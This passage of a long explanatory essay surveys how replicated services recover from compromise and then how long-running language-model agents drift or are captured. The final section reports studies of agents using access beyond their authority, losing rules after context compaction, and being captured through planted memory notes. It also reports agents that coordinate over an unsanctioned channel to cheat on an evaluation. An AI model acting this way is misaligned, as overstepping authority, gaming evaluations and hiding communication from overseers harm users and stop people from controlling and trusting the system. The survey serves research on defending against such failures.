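Faster cleaning can't easily make up for a faster attacker either. If a break-in took a day on average instead of a year, the attacker would be 365 times faster, but the operator would have to clean four replicas 365² times as often, or once every 0.65 seconds, to keep the yearly chance at 1.6 per cent. A reboot alone takes far longer. With hourly cleaning, such an attacker would have about a 20 per cent chance of exceeding the bound each day.

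A service that has to keep running also can't clean all its replicas at once, so it must clean them in turn. With f = 1, this leaves the yearly chance of system compromise almost unchanged. The attacker succeeds by taking one replica while holding another, and at a random moment each of the others was last cleaned half an interval ago on average, whatever the order of the turns. With seven replicas and f = 2, evenly spaced turns reduce the chance by nearly 30 per cent, because the replicas are never all close to the end of their intervals at once.

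But restarting replicas in turn helps an attacker who works on one replica at a time and knows the schedule. The best target is always the replica that restarted most recently, because the attacker can keep it longest. With four replicas, the first capture lasts seven-eighths of an interval on average, compared with half an interval when all replicas restart together. With f = 1, this raises the yearly chance of exceeding the bound by about three-quarters. Because the replicas are never all certain to be clean at the same time, a fast attacker may also stay above the bound for many cycles.

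Platania, Obenshain and colleagues, in *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, calculate the risk for replicas that restart in turn. At the end of each turn, one replica has been exposed for one turn since its last cleaning, another for two, and so on up to n. They use these exposure times to compute the chance that at most f replicas are compromised, then raise it to the power of the number of turns in the system's life.

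They aim for a 95 per cent chance that the system survives 30 years. With seven replicas, a terabyte of data and one restart a day, they report that each replica needs a 54 per cent chance of surviving a year without cleaning. Their printed formula gives about 61 per cent for the same settings, but even at that figure the replicas can be quite weak.

The amount of data limits how often replicas can restart. In tests with seven replicas, reading a terabyte took 2 hours and 24 minutes and fetching a clean copy took another 6 hours and 17 minutes, which allows at most two restarts a day. Going beyond ten replicas added little resilience. The 30-year figure also assumes that every replica fails independently. That assumption is based on how the replicas are built, not on measurements of break-ins.

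### One flaw in every replica

Bessani, Obelheiro and colleagues point out in *On the Effects of Diversity on Intrusion Tolerance* that the security gained from replication depends directly on this assumption of independence. Identical replicas violate it. If all four run the same program and a certain request lets an attacker take control of it, the attacker can send that request to all four and control them within seconds.

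Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that an attacker finds and uses such a flaw. In the four-replica example, the total yearly chance of exceeding the bound is about 15 per cent with weekly cleaning, 6.5 per cent with daily cleaning and 5.1 per cent with hourly cleaning. No cleaning schedule can bring the total below 5 per cent. With daily cleaning, the shared flaw accounts for about three-quarters of the risk.

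Restarting doesn't remove the flaw, because the clean copy of the program contains it too. The attacker can send the same request again as soon as the replicas are back, and may control them nearly all the time even if every cleaning happens on schedule.

Recovery still helps against some bugs that all replicas share. Castro and Liskov mention memory leaks, which slowly use up a machine's memory until it restarts, and bugs that appear only when events happen in a particular order. These seldom affect every replica at once, so a restart can fix one replica before the next fails.

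Replicas with different flaws are harder to compromise at the same time, but Platania and colleagues point out that the attacker needs only f + 1 distinct attacks, so the work grows only in proportion to f + 1. The attacker can develop those attacks on private copies of the software, without touching the service, and then use them all in one afternoon. After a machine is cleaned, the attacker still knows how to break into it. The formula assumes that λ stays the same after every cleaning, but an attacker who needed a year for the first break-in may need a minute to repeat it.

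### What a restart can put back

If the master image is infected, cleaning a machine installs the attacker's code. Rodrigues and Liskov consider an intruder with physical access who replaces the disk from which a machine restarts. In their remedy, the machine's secure coprocessor computes a digest of the code on that disk every time the code is loaded. A separate configuration manager regularly sends each machine a new random number, which the coprocessor signs together with the digests of the code on the disk and the code now running.

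If the disk's digest is wrong, the manager immediately removes and replaces the machine. If no valid reply arrives, the manager waits much longer before doing so. Otherwise an attacker could flood healthy machines with traffic until the manager removed them, which would leave the captured machines with a larger share of the votes.

This check catches a disk that differs from the approved version, but not an approved version that was already infected. When administrators upgrade the software, they give the manager the new digest in advance. If an attacker has altered the upgrade before then, every machine passes the check and every restart installs the altered code. Platania and colleagues keep the operating system on a read-only disc, which administrators must periodically replace with a patched version to remove known flaws, but each replacement could also introduce an infection.

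Corrupted data can also pass the recovery check. A recovering replica compares its data with a digest that f + 1 replicas agree on, which shows that the data match but not that they are right. If an intruder steals a user's password and asks the service to delete that user's files, every correct replica deletes them, and a recovering replica restores the state without them. Platania and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. They say that neither recovery nor different versions of the software help against it.

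A reboot may also fail to repair the machine itself. Zhao and Zhang (2009), in *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Systems*, give the examples of damaged hardware and a compromised hypervisor, the program that runs a computer's virtual machines. An attacker who controls the hypervisor also controls any clean virtual machine started under it. Zhao and Zhang therefore keep a pool of standby machines that outside clients can't reach. In each round, f standby machines replace f active ones, which can then spend hours in repair and get a new disk if necessary.

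This design also removes the reboot from the window of vulnerability. *Proactive Service Migration for Long-Running Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (Zhao, 2008), an earlier version of the work, reports that the window could be as short as 70 seconds, with 30 seconds for two key changes and 40 for four turns of at most ten seconds each. But with eight busy clients, moving just 5 MB took more than ten seconds, so a heavier load meant a longer window.

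### Infections that spread faster than the cure

The analysis so far assumes that a captured replica doesn't help the attacker capture others. A virus that spreads from machine to machine violates that assumption, and whether cleaning can stop it depends on what Kephart and White called the epidemic threshold.

Suppose each infected machine attempts to infect two others a week, and an infection lasts a week on average before someone removes it. While few machines are infected, nearly every attempt succeeds, so each infection causes about two more and the number of infected machines grows. As it grows, more attempts hit machines that are already infected. Growth stops when half the machines are infected, because only half the attempts then succeed and each infection causes one more on average.

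In general, if an infected machine attempts β infections a week and operators cure it at rate δ, the infected fraction settles at 1 − δ/β when β is larger than δ. If δ is larger, each infection causes fewer than one more, and the virus dies out. In the example, finding infections in less than half a week would be enough. Kephart and White, in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly, they thought, because many were below this threshold, with δ larger than β. They also found that viruses spread more slowly than exponentially, which they explained by people exchanging software mostly within small circles.

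The network's structure matters because few machines are in contact with all the others. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) prove in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* that, for a wide range of virus models, the threshold for an infection to die out depends on the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of connections, which measures how well the network lets an infection multiply. In the simplest models, the virus dies out if the cure rate exceeds the infection rate per connection times this eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is 3 for four replicas that are all connected to each other. It is 10 for a central server connected to 100 other machines, although the average machine in that network has only about two connections. An administrator's computer with access to every replica could therefore sustain an infection that would otherwise die out.

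A replicated service can exceed its limit of f compromised replicas even when the virus is below the threshold. Suppose the service has four replicas and tolerates one compromise (f = 1), and one replica is already infected. The virus reaches a second replica at rate 3β, where β is now the rate per connection, and operators cure the first at rate δ. At the threshold these rates are equal, so if cures come at random times, there is a 50 per cent chance that a second replica is infected before the first is cured. To reduce this to 1 per cent, operators would have to cure infections 99 times as fast as they spread. The threshold also doesn't account for an outside attacker who keeps starting new infections.

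### Keeping the replicas different

Running replicas on different operating systems can make them fail separately. The US National Vulnerability Database, which lists published flaws by product, gives some support for this. Its records for eleven operating systems over 18 years show that several combinations shared few flaws, and some shared none for a few years. But the choice of systems matters, and the database can't include flaws that only an attacker knows about.

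Running different programs also makes recovery harder. Two file systems may store the same files as different bytes, so their digests don't match even when both are correct. Platania and colleagues describe BASE, an extension of Castro and Liskov's system that puts a layer over each program to hide these differences, so that a service can use existing software from several suppliers. But the number of operating systems and databases is limited, and an attacker can study each one in advance.

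Platania and colleagues therefore generate a new version of the replica's program at every restart. A special compiler takes a 64-bit random number from the machine's security chip and uses it to vary the program's code without changing what the program does. The compiler inserts instructions that do nothing, replaces others with equivalents, and randomizes how the program uses memory. Many attacks work by jumping to a useful piece of code at a known address, and the new version puts that code somewhere else. The attacker has to adapt the attack to each replica and start again after every restart, which brings the system much closer to the constant λ in the formula.

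In 2000, Castro and Liskov had suggested combining such randomisation with proactive recovery. They thought randomisation was weak on its own but could be very effective in this combination, because the attacker has only a limited time to break each version. Platania and colleagues credit Roeder and Schneider with an earlier system of this kind, called proactive obfuscation. It protected a firewall and a storage service, both with only a few hundred kilobytes of data, and restarted replicas every few minutes.

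However, rearranging the code doesn't correct its logic, so if the program fails to check a password, every rearranged version will too. Randomisation and different operating systems therefore protect against different risks, and Platania and colleagues recommend using both.

The best mix of systems also changes as people discover new flaws. *DIVERSYS* proposes replacing compromised replicas with fresh ones of a different kind, and using an estimate of the current risk to decide when. *Lazarus* (Garcia, Bessani and Neves, 2019) automates the management of such a mix by continuously calculating the risk from several data sources and replacing a potentially vulnerable replica when that risk rises. This shortens the time during which a newly published flaw threatens several replicas, but an unpublished flaw doesn't raise the estimate. The software that chooses the replacements must also be part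 of the trusted base, because an attacker who controlled it could give every replica the same weakness.

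## What can be restored after too many replicas have fallen at once?

Even with daily cleaning, an attacker has a 1.6 per cent chance each year of controlling two of the four replicas in the example service at once. If that happens, what the operator can still save depends on what the attacker wanted.

If the replicas hold shares of a secret, the operator can't undo its theft. A thief who copies enough shares from the same epoch can compute the secret and keep it, no matter how often the operator cleans the machines or refreshes the shares afterwards. The operator can sometimes make the secret useless, for example by replacing a signing key, but nobody can replace a patient's medical history. The operator may not notice the theft, because copying a share changes nothing on the machine and requires no message to the other replicas.

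An agreed record is easier to repair. Captured replicas have to send messages to honest ones to make them accept a false history, and if those messages are signed, the honest replicas can keep them as evidence. Correct copies may also survive. If an attacker alters three of four copies of a ledger, the fourth is still correct, but the operator needs evidence to identify it because a vote among the copies would reject it.

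Repairing the record doesn't reverse what people did while it was wrong. A shop that shipped goods for a payment that later disappears has still lost the goods.

### Two histories with the same signatures

*Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) describes a recovery procedure for replicated ledgers such as blockchains. A replica finalizes an entry when it treats the entry as settled and lets clients act on it. A consistency violation occurs when honest replicas finalize conflicting histories.

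Suppose ten replicas tolerate three faults, and each entry needs seven signed votes. An attacker controls four replicas and delays all messages between two groups of three honest replicas. The attacker's four replicas vote with the first group to record that a customer paid shop A, and with the second group to record that the customer paid shop B with the same money. Each payment gets seven votes, so both shops ship their goods.

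Once the delayed messages arrive, every honest replica can see two sets of seven signatures for conflicting entries, with four signers in common. An honest replica never signs both entries, so the signatures prove all four guilty. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's procedure works with any accountable protocol, one where every consistency violation produces proof against a guaranteed fraction of the replicas, in this case a third.

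Castro and Liskov's system with proactive recovery can't produce such proof from its ordinary messages, because it authenticates them with MACs, which prove nothing to a third party.

The attacker also leaves no evidence if its four replicas stop voting. The remaining six are one too few to finalize anything, so the service stops. The honest replicas can't tell whether the missing four are corrupt or slow, so they have no grounds for removing them. The procedure can repair a contradiction, but an attacker who only wants to stop the service can do so without triggering it.

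### Agreeing on the guilty and on the past

Proof of guilt doesn't restart the service by itself. The honest replicas may hold evidence against different culprits, and they have finalized different histories. They have to agree on whom to remove and where to restart. A replica that detects a violation stops its normal work, and recovery then proceeds as follows:

1. Each replica signs a copy of the history it has finalized, sends it to the others and waits for theirs.
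2. A leader proposes a set of provably guilty replicas to remove and a history from which to restart. This must be the longest history that the reports of more than half of the remaining replicas contain.
3. The remaining replicas check the evidence and the reports, and vote on the proposal in two rounds. If more than half of them accept it, they restart the service without the guilty replicas. Otherwise, the next leader in a randomly chosen order takes over.

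The procedure relies on a second limit on message delays. In normal operation, the service assumes only that from some unknown point on, messages arrive within a short time Δ, perhaps a second. Recovery also needs a much longer limit, Δ\*, perhaps an hour, to hold from around the time of the violation until recovery is complete. If messages take longer than Δ\*, the service keeps its usual guarantees against an attacker who controls less than a third of the replicas, but it may be unable to recover from a larger attack.

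This longer limit determines which entries are safe. A replica "strongly finalizes" an entry after keeping it for 2Δ\*, or two hours in this example, without detecting a violation. The votes for the entry reach every honest replica within the first hour. If one of them has already finalized something contradictory, the evidence comes back within the second hour. If no evidence arrives, all honest replicas have finalized the entry, and all their reports contain it. Honest replicas make up more than half of those remaining, so the new starting history contains the entry too.

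Recovery can therefore undo only entries that a replica finalized in the last two hours. A shop that waits that long before shipping is safe from a reversal, as long as the attacker controls fewer than two-thirds of the replicas and the one-hour limit holds.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that some rollback is unavoidable. In the example, each group of honest replicas has to keep working without the other, because the other may have crashed. The two groups can finalize contradictory entries for as long as the attacker keeps them apart. If that time is unlimited, so is the amount the service may have to undo. The proof shows that the rollback must grow in proportion to Δ\*, but leaves open whether it could be less than 2Δ\*.

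The service is down during recovery. If Δ\* is an hour, recovery takes up to ten hours when the first leader is honest, and each corrupt leader before an honest one can add eight more.

### How many violations an attacker can cause

If five of the ten replicas are corrupt, the first violation exposes at least four of them. That leaves at most one corrupt replica among six, which the smaller group can tolerate, so the attacker can't cause a second violation.

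With six corrupt replicas, two of the six replicas left after the first removal may be corrupt. If this smaller group needs four votes for each entry, the two corrupt replicas can split the four honest ones into pairs and vote with each pair for a different entry. This second violation exposes them, and removing them leaves only honest replicas. With seven corrupt replicas, three of the six left after the first removal may be corrupt, so the honest ones no longer have the majority they need to agree on a recovery.

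The general limits follow in the same way. The first removal takes out at least a third of the replicas. The rest can tolerate corruption of less than a third of their number, or two-ninths of the original group. An attacker with less than 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9 of all replicas can therefore cause at most one violation, and an attacker with less than two-thirds can cause at most two. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that these limits are the best possible for protocols that keep the usual guarantee of progress. Beyond two-thirds, no protocol can limit both the rollback and the number of violations, unless the limit on violations grows with the number of replicas.

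These limits also hold against an adaptive attacker, but they apply to the total number of replicas ever corrupted. The procedure only removes replicas, so a mobile attacker could reduce the group from ten to six, then break into two of those six and reduce it to four. A service that has to last ten years would need replacements for the removed replicas.

### A repair that leaves the attackers in place

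*Orcaella* (Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino, 2026) describes a protocol that lets each client choose between speed and safety. In one configuration with 99 replicas, a certificate consists of matching signed messages from 77 of them. A client can accept an entry after one certificate of votes, which takes two message delays. This is safe if at most 16 replicas sign conflicting messages.

A more cautious client waits for two more certificates, which takes four message delays in total. After seeing the votes, each honest replica signs at most one checkpoint for each position in the history. Any two sets of 77 signers share at least 55 replicas, so two conflicting checkpoints would require at least 55 replicas to sign both. The slower path therefore stays safe even if 54 replicas, a majority, sign conflicting messages. Up to 16 of these may misbehave in any way, but the other 38 must keep taking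 part in the protocol. Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino call such replicas alive-but-corrupt. They might belong to someone who wants to spend money twice but doesn't want to stop the service.

If more than 16 replicas are corrupt, the fast path can fork, with two different entries for the same position both getting a certificate. A replica that sees both certificates stops working and sends them to all the others as evidence of the fork. The replicas then exchange all the certificates they have, using a broadcast method that works even when most replicas are corrupt, as long as messages arrive within a known time. With 54 corrupt replicas, this takes 55 rounds. The replicas restart from the highest checkpoint, so every entry that a client accepted on the slower path survives, but entries accepted on the fast path may be lost.

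A cautious client in Orcaella thus waits four message delays for an entry that will survive, instead of 2Δ\* as in Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's procedure. Only the recovery relies on a fixed time limit. In return, the service tolerates only 22 offline replicas, whereas an ordinary protocol with 99 replicas tolerates 32 faults of any kind.

But the restarted group contains the same 99 replicas, including those that caused the fork. Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino acknowledge that these replicas can immediately cause another fork, so recovery restores progress only until then. The attacker can't undo what cautious clients have accepted, but it can keep interrupting the service and reversing fast-path entries.

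Each fork proves that at least 17 replicas signed conflicting messages, and Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino leave it to the operator to exclude them. If 54 replicas were corrupt and the operator removes 17 of them, then 37 of the remaining 82 are still corrupt. A group of 82 can tolerate at most 16 corrupt ones on the fast path, so the operator may have to exclude replicas again after further forks.

In a service with proactive recovery, the operator could clean a replica caught misbehaving instead of excluding it. The attacker may have left by the time the evidence arrives, so permanent exclusion could waste a healthy machine. The evidence implicates the machine's old signing key, so the cleaned machine would need a new one. It would also need different software if the attacker got in through a flaw the replicas share. Otherwise the repair would last no longer than it does in Orcaella.

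### When the attacker only blocks servers

Removal and cleaning are unnecessary if the attacker never changes anything on the machines. *A Lightweight Approach for State Machine Replication* (Cachin, Dou and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can cut any number of servers off the network and choose different ones in every round. The disconnected servers keep their data and follow the protocol. The attacker learns what the servers do after a delay of one round, and messages between connected servers arrive within the round.

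In every round, each server requests the command logs of six randomly chosen servers. If at least three respond, it picks three of the logs it receives, adopts the middle one in alphabetical order, and adds any known commands that are missing. If fewer than three respond, it deletes its own log because it may be out of date. The service has no leader for an attacker to block, and it keeps making progress if the attacker blocks at most a tenth of the servers in each round.

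A larger attack makes the servers delete their logs in a chain reaction, since a server without a log can't answer the others. If 30 per cent of the servers have a log, the share falls to about 26 per cent after the next round, then to 18, 7 and 0.7 per cent, even if the attacker stops blocking. Cachin and colleagues call this a death spiral, but it also protects against an attacker who splits the network. Any group with 70 per cent of the servers or fewer loses all its logs, so two groups can't keep building different histories.

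The servers can recover without their logs because they also store numbered checkpoints, which contain the service's data and the older commands waiting to take effect. After an attack, the servers query one another to determine whether a reset is necessary. If no server reports that it is working normally, they all return to the newest checkpoint. Commands too recent to be in it may be lost, but no server undoes a command it has committed.

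To create a rival history, the attacker would have to hide the newest checkpoint while other servers make a different one. Nearly a third of the servers, or more, have the newest checkpoint. If the attacker keeps blocking almost all of them, the rest get too few answers and lose their logs, so they can't make a checkpoint. If it lets enough of them answer, the newest checkpoint spreads before any server makes another.

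The service returns to normal within a number of rounds proportional to log n after the attack ends. Further attacks can delay the service but can't damage what the service has already committed. These guarantees hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of servers grows, so they mean little for a service with four or ten replicas.

They also depend on every server being honest. Cachin and colleagues suggest the approach could be extended to tolerate about √n malicious servers, because earlier work showed that adopting the middle value can withstand that many. But in the recovery, a server that gets enough answers adopts the checkpoint with the highest number. One captured server could put a very high number on a false checkpoint, and the honest servers would copy it and pass it on.

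## How do the parts of a long-running AI system drift or get captured?

A replica in Castro and Liskov's service runs a fixed program, so clean code and a correct copy of the data are enough to restore it. A language-model agent is harder to restore because its behaviour depends on the text it has collected. The agent is a language model, a program that continues the text it receives, running in a loop. It reads a task, calls tools such as a web search or a command line, reads the results and decides what to do next.

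An agent drifts when its behaviour gradually moves away from its specification without an attacker's involvement. It is captured when an outside party or another compromised component controls its behaviour. A fault bound has to cover both, but an operator can try to measure how often drift happens, while an attacker chooses when and how often to attack.

### Four places where a change can persist

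| Where | How a change enters | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces | Further training, or someone replacing the file | Until someone loads other weights | Loading a verified earlier copy |
| Working context, the text the model reads at each step | Every message, tool result and summary | Until the session ends or a summary omits it | Starting a new session |
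| Stored memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions | The agent saves a note | Over any number of sessions | Deleting the note and everything based on it |
| Credentials and tools | The agent builds or installs a tool, or someone grants or copies a key | Until someone revokes the key or uninstalls the tool | Revoking keys and reinstalling approved tools |

Only the context disappears by itself. Even then, a new session that loads a corrupted memory starts out corrupted.

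### Weights that change during use

If an operator never retrains an agent, its weights stay the same however long it runs. But some agents train on tasks they generate themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied one such method, in which a model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. They trained two models for 200 steps and tested them on a standard set of harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually, although there was no attacker.

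Another agent, which operates a computer, stopped avoiding phishing websites after it trained on its own failures. The two models in the 200-step experiment had only 7 billion parameters each, so the speed of their decline is weak evidence of how fast larger models would decline. That speed is also measured per training step, and the decline stops when training stops.

### Holding a goal over a long task

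Most of the evidence on drift concerns the working context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. Standing instructions in the system prompt set a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The model traded stocks each quarter while emails and news articles argued for a competing goal, such as profit, but never ordered it to change goals. The drift score compared the share of the budget that a model put into stocks suited to its assigned goal with and without this pressure. If the share was 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score was 0.2.

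The four models were from 2024. When the system prompt just stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the models to pursue only that goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder version, the models first had to pursue the other goal for up to 64 steps and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never received a drift score above zero in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept slightly too many of its old stocks.

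Length alone doesn't seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated one token (a word or part of a word), the models mostly drifted much less. When they replaced only the models' own replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. They suggest that models tend to continue their earlier pattern of behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

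*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models all showed essentially no drift over 30 steps under pressure, while GPT-4o mini drifted again. This is an improvement, but each model had only ten runs, and a model that drifts in one run out of four could still produce ten runs without drift.

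Correcting the instructions doesn't always undo the influence of earlier context. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps but left the history in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one.

Coding agents can also change within a few tasks. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three agents twelve tasks in a row and one rule to follow throughout, with ten runs per experiment. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by not rechecking a user's login, while comments in the code argued for more security. GPT-5 mini's violations rose from zero to 100 per cent by the ninth task, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the rule. GPT-5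 mini broke this rule in favour of more security, but Grok Code Fast 1 broke a privacy rule when comments argued for more useful data.

This per-task rate isn't constant. GPT-5 mini was reliable at the start and certain to break the rule by the ninth task, which an average over the twelve tasks would not show.

Such experiments measure either drift or capture, depending on who writes the messages. If an email changes the agent's goal, that is drift when the sender is a worried investor and capture when the sender wants to redirect the agent. The agent may respond identically to both, but an attacker can send as many emails as they like.

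### Changes that level off

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) did not find, in short conversations, the steadily accumulating drift that would eventually make every long session go wrong. At each turn, the researchers compared the probabilities that three openly available models gave to possible next words with those given by a stronger model, GPT-4.1. The gap fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing.

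They estimated that level by fitting the change in the gap from one turn to the next as a + b × gap. If b is negative, large gaps tend to shrink, and the gap settles at −a/b, which can still be large. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the experimenters repeated the goal during the conversation. Short, noisy series tend to produce a negative b even when nothing pulls the gap back, so the flat curves are better evidence than the fitted numbers.

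Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 much longer sessions of real work, mostly in software development, with up to 2,484 user messages each. At various points in a session, they copied it, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, which left the original unchanged. A typical question was which programming language the model liked best, and a model that would normally say it has no preferences might now answer "Python".

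On one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models moved away from their usual assistant style by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift was often present at the first point tested and didn't grow steadily afterwards. One short reminder restored the usual style in nearly all the models that Ding and colleagues measured, and the effect showed no sign of wearing off.

These results concern style rather than goals, and an agent that names a favourite language may still do its job correctly. Agents with the real history in their context used tools more accurately on the same task, probably because they still had the relevant details. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the kind of conversation also matters: technical questions and clearly limited tasks keep models in their assistant role, while emotional disclosures and questions about a model's own inner workings shift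 them away from it.

### Rules that a summary leaves out

A model's context has a maximum length, so the software around the model periodically replaces older text with a short summary. This process, called compaction, can remove a rule the model was given. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents a rule, such as not sending email outside the company, then some other work, and finally a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule with the full history in context, but after a single compaction they broke rules in 30 per cent of cases.

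DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rules in 59 per cent of cases, Gemini-3.5-flash in 4 per cent and GLM-5.1 in none. But GLM-5.1 did well because its own summaries were good. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules in 53 per cent of cases. Across the models for which Chen checked the summaries, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38 per cent of those it had dropped.

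Where a rule is stored therefore matters as much as which model reads it. Rules in the system prompt survived because the software doesn't compact that part. Violations of company-specific rules elsewhere in the context rose most, from zero to 50 per cent. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 percentage points. Models learn those norms in training, so a copy remains in the weights.

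### Notes that outlast the session

Stored memory carries changes from one session to the next. *MemoryDojo* (2026) formally models an agent that reads its memory before each session and updates it afterwards. A false note from session 5 can therefore influence session 6, and the notes from session 6 may repeat it. Deleting the original note would then leave the copies.

An agent's saved notes can do harm even if no attacker has planted anything in them. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and save the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code without these notes, but only 54.4 per cent with them. With the notes, it carried out 20.6 per cent of the requests and neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter. The weights hadn't changed, so removing the notes would restore the original agent.

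In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models invented work histories in which some action had earned good feedback. A customer-service agent, for instance, might learn that refunds please customers and start offering them to people who haven't asked. Leading models repeated the action that had earned good feedback in over 60 per cent of the 40 cases, against the interests of the user or the company. The researchers wrote the histories to create this conflict, so the figure doesn't measure how often it arises in ordinary work.

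When an outsider plants the note, the agent is captured. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single planted note can influence an agent for a long time. It also found that agents that save and retrieve notes more readily are easier to exploit. Defences are still scarce, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026). The attacker needs access only once. By Castro and Liskov's way of counting, the agent stays faulty until someone removes the note, even if the attacker left months ago.

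### Access beyond what the task needs

Agents also drift in how they use their credentials and tools. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that took more work and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. In one example, an agent had everything it needed to draft a follow-up email but also searched a manager's mailbox.

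The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs, with no attacker involved. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 3 per cent, but it completed only 27 per cent of the tasks, so it may have done too little to overstep. For 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping. However, reviewers who manually checked 20 tasks found the permitted route workable in only 14.

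These are rates per task in a test that always offers a shortcut. Cao and colleagues say they don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

A new tool stays installed after the session ends, whereas overstepping may leave nothing behind. Shao and colleagues found that agents which build and reuse their own tools introduced potential security flaws in more than 76 per cent of cases. When agents looked for tools on the internet, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93 per cent of the time. The flaws in self-built tools are a form of drift, while a malicious tool lets its maker capture the agent. Giving the agent a fresh context and a clean copy of the weights would not remove either kind of tool.

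### From one agent to the next

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's context. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps until it had drifted, then had a newer model take over with the whole history. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

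Whether a model recovers depends on the setting, though. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put patients in a prescribed order, nearly all the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think this may be because the agents had a simpler set of actions to choose from.

Factual errors can spread in the same way. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes chains in which each agent sees the original question and all earlier answers. It scores every answer for errors, and comparing successive scores shows whether errors grow or shrink along the chain.

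*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives the first agent a known error and counts how many agents have adopted it after each round of messages. In a chain, the error advances one agent at a time, but in a denser network an agent may hear it from several others at once. If each of three neighbours independently had a 20 per cent chance of persuading an agent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. These counts give a rate of spread per round, but comparing it with an epidemic threshold would also require the rate at which agents discard the error.

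In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unsanctioned channel, and agents coordinated over several days to cheat on an evaluation, according to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### From single events to a rate

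Setting a limit on faults within a time window requires a rate of compromises per hour, which none of these experiments measures. Saebo and colleagues and Cao and colleagues count violations per task, and Chen counts them per compaction followed by a forbidden request. To convert these figures to hourly rates, an operator has to know how often the triggering event occurs. Suppose an agent compacts its context ten times a day, and a forbidden request follows one compaction in a hundred. At Chen's average violation rate of 30 per cent, the agent would break a rule 0.03 times a day, or about once a month.

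An attacker trying to capture part of the system controls the number of attempts. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed, capture takes about three months on average at one attempt a day, but only a few hours at a thousand a day. A measured success rate therefore can't bound the risk of capture unless something else limits the number of attempts.

Research on task failures comes closest to providing a rate over time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's failure rate is constant, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. These hours are the time a person would need, not the agent's running time. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

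Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't establish whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing in each hour on half of its tasks, and a 50 per cent chance in each hour on the other half. It completes 70 per cent of one-hour tasks, 53 per cent of two-hour tasks and 43 per cent of three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 30 per cent in the first hour to 24 per cent in the second and 19 per cent in the third, although it is constant within every task.

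Repeated runs provide the missing information. In the example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 53 per cent of the time, as often as one run of a two-hour task. If failures became more likely later in a task, two successes would be as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long. Zhao found this pattern in METR's data for five leading models, which is evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. But the result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in a newer version of the data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. The pattern could also arise if human time is a poor measure of a task's difficulty.

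Restarting a healthy agent on a schedule lowers its failure rate only if that rate rises during a run. But task failure is different from compromise, because a captured agent may complete every task for as long as that suits the attacker.

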